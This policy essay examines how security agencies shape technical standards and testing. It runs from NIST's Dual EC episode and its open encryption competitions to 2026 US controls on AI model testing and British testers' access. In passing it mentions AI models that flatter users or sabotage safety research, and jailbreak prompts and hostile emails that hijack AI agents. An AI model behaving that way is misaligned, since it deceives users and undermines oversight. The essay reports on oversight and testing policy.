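The reviewers had only a few weeks and could not read the internal emails, which were still awaiting release. The NSA was checking its correspondence with NIST and sent nobody to the main meeting. Felten believed NIST had acted in good faith. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, found NIST's explanations plausible but said he could not tell whether NIST had been complicit.

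None of the experts wanted NIST to stop consulting the NSA, whose advice had sometimes been excellent. In the 1970s the NSA changed the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and cryptographers later realised that the change protected it against an attack they hadn't known about at the time. But the agency also pushed for a key of 56 bits instead of 64, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. An outsider could not easily have told which change was helpful and which was harmful.

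The committee therefore recommended that NIST develop the ability to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It wanted more staff cryptographers, better records and more open competitions, and it asked NIST's leaders to seek changes to the consultation requirement where that requirement limited their independence. Ronald Rivest of MIT, one of the seven committee members, suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers to replace what he called "just a handful".

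NIST adopted new procedures in March 2016 (NIST, 2016). It promised to name any agency that designed an algorithm, to answer public comments publicly, and to explain every substantial change to a draft. *NIST outlines process for creating strong encryption standards* (Federal Times, 2016) reports that NIST also made "global acceptability" one of its principles in response to public comments. NIST's stated reason was that American companies sell products based on its standards all over the world.

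The reform left the basic conflict in place. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies still met every month. NIST could not always name the NSA employees involved. If classified information affected a standard, the public would get at most a summary.

### What the open competitions did differently

In the early 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret algorithm while two government agencies held the keys. Industry and many members of Congress opposed it, and few people used it. NIST used a better process in 1997, when it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

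Fifteen designs qualified for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) competition. Their designers had to publish them in full and explain their choices, and each team had good reason to look for faults in its rivals' work. Cryptographers found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's entry as soon as it was presented. NIST cut the field to five. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a long report giving its reasons.

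AES, a Belgian design, became an American standard without any obvious loss to the United States. The NSA approved it for protecting top-secret information. It also became part of Wi-Fi security, including the 802.11i standard that prevailed over China's rival standard, WAPI. American companies gained a cipher that foreign customers had little reason to suspect, because its designers were Belgian and its workings were public.

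Published reasons matter most when a standard contains constants that someone could have chosen dishonestly. The NSA generated the elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures from starting numbers it never explained. Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried about a million starting numbers until it found one. No such weakness has come to light. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) found in *How to manipulate curve standards* that how difficult this kind of sabotage is depends on what justification the public demands before it accepts a curve.

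Preneel thought that AES and a later competition for SHA-3, a method for making digital fingerprints of files, had raised confidence in NIST. But the agency adopted Dual EC only five years after it published AES, so a good procedure for one standard did not protect the next. The loss of trust also affected SHA-3. In 2013 NIST proposed making SHA-3 faster by lowering one of its security margins, and SHA-3's European designers supported the change. After the Snowden leaks many cryptographers suspected sabotage, and NIST dropped the proposal.

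NIST's largest test since then has been the search for encryption that resists quantum computers, which could one day break most of today's methods for exchanging keys. It asked for proposals in 2016 and accepted 69 for the first round. In 2022 it chose four, most of them from teams with many European members, and it published the first three standards in August 2024. It later selected a backup method for exchanging keys, based on different mathematics. Rivest had urged NIST to keep such alternatives in case a standard failed.

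The competition showed why alternatives were needed. One entry, SIKE, came from a team that included researchers at Microsoft and Amazon. Two cryptographers in Belgium broke it in 2022, after more than four years of public scrutiny, with a program that ran for about an hour on a single processor core. Open review helped expose the flaw before SIKE became a standard, but it took years and cannot guarantee that the winners have no similar flaw.

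Suspicion of the NSA has also persisted. Bernstein, who had helped design several entries in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant algorithms, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA over the competition. In 2025 a Chinese standards institute began its own worldwide search for such algorithms. China has long promoted its own ciphers, so it might have done this even without suspicion of the NSA. American companies may eventually have to support two sets of standards. NIST's competitions seem to have restored enough trust for most of the world to use its encryption, though some people still distrust the agency.

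### The Huawei restrictions

Dual EC damaged trust through secret influence. In 2019 the US government openly but unintentionally weakened American influence over standards. That May the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, the export blacklist to which it later added SenseTime. American firms now needed a licence to share most technology with Huawei, which was one of the most active participants in setting standards for 5G mobile networks.

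Standards committees work by exchanging technical proposals, so companies feared that simply attending a meeting could break the law. *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (Hill, 2019) reported that more than two dozen American standards groups had asked the Commerce Department in June for a clear exemption. The head of ANSI, which coordinates American standards, warned of a "devastating effect" on US competitiveness.

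A temporary licence had allowed work on 5G standards, but the department removed that provision in August because it thought the existing rules were sufficient. It also published advice on what firms could not do. The advice barred them, for instance, from exchanging information about American technology in closed working groups that included Huawei, according to RCR Wireless News' *Commerce Department issues rule to allow standards work with Huawei*. The department then had to change the rules three times:

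| Year | What firms could share for standards work without a licence | What the change left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Less sensitive technology, with Huawei and its affiliates | Other companies on the list |
| 2022 | The same technology, plus some software and encryption, with many more listed companies | Companies subject to certain other restrictions, including over 400 added since 2020 |
| 2024 | The same material, which export controls no longer covered when firms used it for standards work | More sensitive technology |

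The U.S. Department of Commerce cited Huawei's "pervasive participation" in standards bodies as one reason for the 2020 change. Most of the 22 people and organisations that commented on the new rule said it had not removed the uncertainty. According to *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, they found the rule's definitions confusing. The department dropped those definitions in 2022.

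Firms held back, though it is unclear how many left meetings altogether. In *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, wrote that uncertainty had caused American companies to "limit their participation". Two years later, in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, it wrote that companies had stopped sharing information and that American participation had in some cases ended. Standards bodies had also come to see the United States as a "less than ideal place" to meet. The RISC-V Foundation, a standards body that maintains an open design for computer chips, had already moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions.

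The Bureau relied mainly on comments from companies and standards groups, which wanted looser rules, and it gave no count of missed meetings or lost proposals. Its admission is still persuasive, because an agency that enforces export controls has little reason to exaggerate the harm they cause. It concluded that losing American leadership in standards threatened national security more than releasing some low-level technology.

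*Who steps into the void*, a study of 67 companies in 535 meetings of 3GPP, the main body for mobile phone standards, found that companies on neither side of the dispute gained influence if they could replace one side technically or act as a go-between. The study does not establish that the resulting standards were worse, or that American companies sold less because of them. The standards dispute also doesn't show whether the blacklist was a good policy overall, since its main purpose was to keep technology from Huawei.

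### Why a published measurement is harder to corrupt

Both cases concern documentary standards, which are easier to influence secretly than published measurements. Dual EC illustrates the difference, because it had both a measurable bias and a back door. Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands detected the bias by running the generator and counting the results, which anyone could do. That method could not reveal the back door, because an honestly chosen Q looks exactly like one chosen to create a back door.

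An AI test with public questions, run on a model that anyone can download, is more like the bias. If an institute reported a false score, a laboratory in another country could repeat the test and find the discrepancy. The institute could still choose questions that favoured its own country's models, but critics could see and dispute that choice. Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test, and much of the official testing of advanced AI is now confidential.

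In the Huawei case, the Commerce Department thought in August 2019 that its existing rules were clear enough, but companies' lawyers disagreed. The same could happen with international AI comparisons, even though export controls should rarely apply to a comparison that used a public benchmark and an open model, because most of the information involved would already be published. If governments want American and Chinese laboratories to compare AI tests, they should put the permission in writing before inviting anyone.

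## AI testing under national security control in 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA) influenced Dual EC secretly, but it has an official role in testing AI. Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director decides which AI models are skilled enough at hacking to need special handling. Over the next few months, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, told its own testing centre to stop publishing results, and asked American developers to keep new models from British testers. Much of what the public knows about these events comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

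### The case for secrecy

Some test results are dangerous to publish. If testers find a prompt that makes a model produce instructions for a nerve agent, anyone who reads the prompt can use it until the developer fixes the model. Even a ranking of models by hacking skill would help criminals choose which one to use.

Testing for weapons risks also requires people with access to secrets. A chemist who knows only the public literature may not notice when a model supplies the one step that classified research found difficult. The US centre therefore works with a taskforce of experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and other agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The centre set up the taskforce before dropping "safety" from its name. AISI has similar ties. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer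 of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Supporters of a security focus also expect it to attract money. It has in Britain, where AISI's extra £120 million was part of a package of security spending. In the United States, it has so far brought agencies more work than money. They have to carry out Trump's order with existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for one of its main new tasks, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also helps to run the new tests, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

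### From "safety" to "security"

The British institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, and the American institute did the same in June. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy, from an emphasis on safety under President Biden to one on security threats such as cyberattacks under President Trump. Safety here includes making AI act in line with human values.

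The new names had little immediate effect on what the institutes published. Securitization theory, which political scientists in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s, helps to explain the delay. According to the theory, calling something a security threat leads to exceptional measures only once an audience that matters has accepted the claim. In Washington that seems to have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in their own defences.

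### The June order

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary procedure for developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
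2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

NIST, the testing centre's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The order also rules out using the procedure to require licences for new models.

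### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control office ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public that week. The company withdrew both models from general use, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality. Both became available again on 1 July.

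The Brennan Center writes that the department apparently acted after another company warned it of a gap in the models' safeguards. The classified test did not yet exist when the department acted. The centre's director reportedly received a briefing on the models' abilities, and his staff seem to have tested at least one model a few days before the withdrawal. But Transformer reports that the results had little influence, and describes a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

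Some people suspected a political motive for the restriction. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration denied any connection. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical of the government but concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

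### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would at first release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release about 12 days later. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies also needed government approval for their lists of partners with early access to restricted models. That report relies on two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, and the White House says participation is voluntary.

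The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name. It argues that developers may legally refuse a request, but all of them have seen what happened to Anthropic. The legal publication Just Security argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing without a basis in law, and the June order cites no statute that would allow it. This gives developers limited protection, because the Commerce Department used its existing export powers against Anthropic instead.

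Outsiders cannot check how voluntary the procedure is, because the government has not published it. Officials finished the framework in August, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, a non-profit suing under freedom of information law reached an agreement with the government over documents about the framework. The national cyber director's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

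### The dispute over AISI's access

AISI usually tests leading American models before release. In September, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, and AISI's director publicly acknowledged that the institute had no access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add foreign partners.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were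 secure before foreign partners received the models, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news without confirmation from the White House or the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1.

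Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it like any other customer, but by then it is too late for the developer to fix its weaknesses before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that both companies launched new models on 22 September, two days before the dispute became public.

### The American centre's loss of independence

In May the US centre announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and its director called "independent, vigorous measurement science" essential, the Miami Herald reported. That month the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about the centre's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

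In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's order. The officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reported reason was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials finished the framework, the order's last required step, in August, but the centre had still not resumed publishing in November.

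The White House has also moved closer to running the centre. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. An unnamed official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, according to ABC News, two anonymous former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

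Defenders of the move think it could give the centre more prominence and money. They have a point, since the centre tested Anthropic's models in June but hardly affected the decision about them. But access to the president's advisers also gives those advisers more influence over the centre.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes mistakes in AI tests harder to find. In the first joint test by AI institutes, the mathematics score that Singapore recorded for the model rose by more than six points after the three teams compared their code and read the model's answers together. Few people can examine a classified test this way, and they may all work for the agencies that wrote it.

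The problem is greatest when officials use a score as a threshold. Suppose the NSA designated any model that completed at least half of 100 hacking tasks. A model with a 45% chance of success on each task would have about an 18% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 1,000 tasks, that chance would fall below 0.1%. A developer that does not know the number of tasks or the margin of error cannot tell whether its model was designated because of its hacking ability or by chance.

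This harm is already visible in the record, although secrecy did not begin with Trump. The centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require public reporting either, and most of its 40 evaluations were never public. In June, readers mainly lost its reports on Chinese models. The latest, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, had appeared on 1 May. These reports generally supported the administration's claim that American AI was better, so officials who cared only about propaganda would probably have let the centre keep publishing them.

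### Pressure on the testers

Officials can make test results misleading without falsifying any scores. If an American and a Chinese model are equally good, each should win about half of a long series of comparisons, but an agency could publish only the American wins. Officials can also influence the results by choosing who runs the tests. The White House removed one director of the centre, Collin Burns, after four days, and Transformer reports that hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer, was part of the reason.

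Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding, though critics told the Associated Press that it might alter or play down results to please the technology industry. With Anthropic's models, officials seem to have largely ignored the centre's tests rather than altered the results.

The NSA has its own conflict of interest because it also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to keep quiet about a flaw that a model has found. The order partly addresses this by creating the clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. But the NSA also helps to set up the clearinghouse, so the clearinghouse's success will depend on whether the agency discloses flaws it would rather use.

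### Allies and foreign customers

Losing British testers also hurts Americans. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. The American centre may have reported flaws confidentially, so this does not prove that its testers are worse. Either way, two teams usually find more flaws than one. If each independently found 60% of a model's serious flaws, together they would find 84%.

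Testing in sequence also takes longer. If American agencies use their full 30 days before AISI can start, the developer must either delay its release or give AISI less time. The case for letting American agencies test first is strongest for a model like Mythos, because each extra organisation that has it before software makers fix the flaws increases the risk of a leak. It is weaker for a model the developer is about to sell to the public.

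Foreign governments may come to distrust American results, but this is less certain. The concern is reasonable after Dual EC, but no government is known to have rejected one of the centre's AI results because of the security agencies' role. In July 2026, a month after the centre's reports stopped, the International Network still published a guide based mainly on NIST's draft. This suggests that governments can trust NIST's published methods even if they doubt its secret results.

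Foreign customers who relied on Fable 5 lost access for almost three weeks. In June RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. That is plausible, since a hospital or bank will hesitate to depend on software that a foreign government can switch off. But one short interruption does not show that customers have changed supplier, and some may prefer a better American model despite the risk.

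### A narrower set of questions

Security agencies tend to fund research on the threats they are responsible for. Trump's order defines a covered model solely by its "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it was unusually good at deceiving its users or could help with a biological weapon. Developers could still test for those dangers, but the order gives them no incentive to do so.

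The narrowing appears in the order but has not spread to all publicly funded research. AISI still studies whether models flatter their users or sabotage safety research, and it funds work on interpretability. NIST still publishes general guidance on statistics and test design. Further narrowing is still a prediction, but it could happen quickly at the American centre, where new classified work would compete for a small staff's time.

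### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to separate methods from results. For its classified hacking test, the government could publish the number of tasks, the scoring rules, the margin of error and the threshold without releasing the tasks. It could publish ordinary results in full, such as how easily a hostile email can take control of an AI agent. The US road safety agency publishes its crash test results this way, and buyers use them to compare cars.

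The Republican senator Ted Budd made a similar request in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published tests help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. There is good reason to keep dangerous methods secret, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards, but not to stop all of the centre's reports.

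Delayed publication suits software flaws. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The centre could set a similar deadline for publishing each report and require an official to give written reasons for any extension. Delay works less well for findings about biological weapons, because a dangerous recipe remains dangerous after a software company updates its product.

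The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would give the centre a legal basis and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, according to two unnamed sources who spoke to Transformer. The Defense Department would give it easier access to classified expertise, but foreign governments would find its results harder to trust. A legal basis alone would not have prevented the halt in publication, wherever the centre sat. To protect the centre's independence, Congress would also need to require regular reports and limit the president's power to dismiss the director.

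The Brennan Center points out that Congress could go further and create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Combining testing and licensing might make companies less open with the testers, as it could in Britain. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and possibly a congressional veto. These checks would apply to the official who restricts a model, so a separate body could still measure models.

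Outside experts with security clearances could review the tests that must stay secret. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a partial precedent, because the reviewers read the internal version and then published their own judgement. By contrast, the reviewers of NIST's encryption work in 2014 could not see the internal emails about Dual EC. Reviewers of the classified AI test would need the full record and the right to publish their conclusions, even if officials removed dangerous details. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his own council of science advisers, but that would not replace independent review.

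Britain needs a firmer agreement on access. The American and British institutes' existing memorandum on sharing research and model testing did not prevent the September request. A better agreement would let AISI begin testing at the same time as American agencies, under the same secrecy rules, and would require either government to explain any interruption in writing. The White House could still refuse access to an exceptionally dangerous model, but it would have to explain why AISI's testers were a greater risk than the American companies that already had it.
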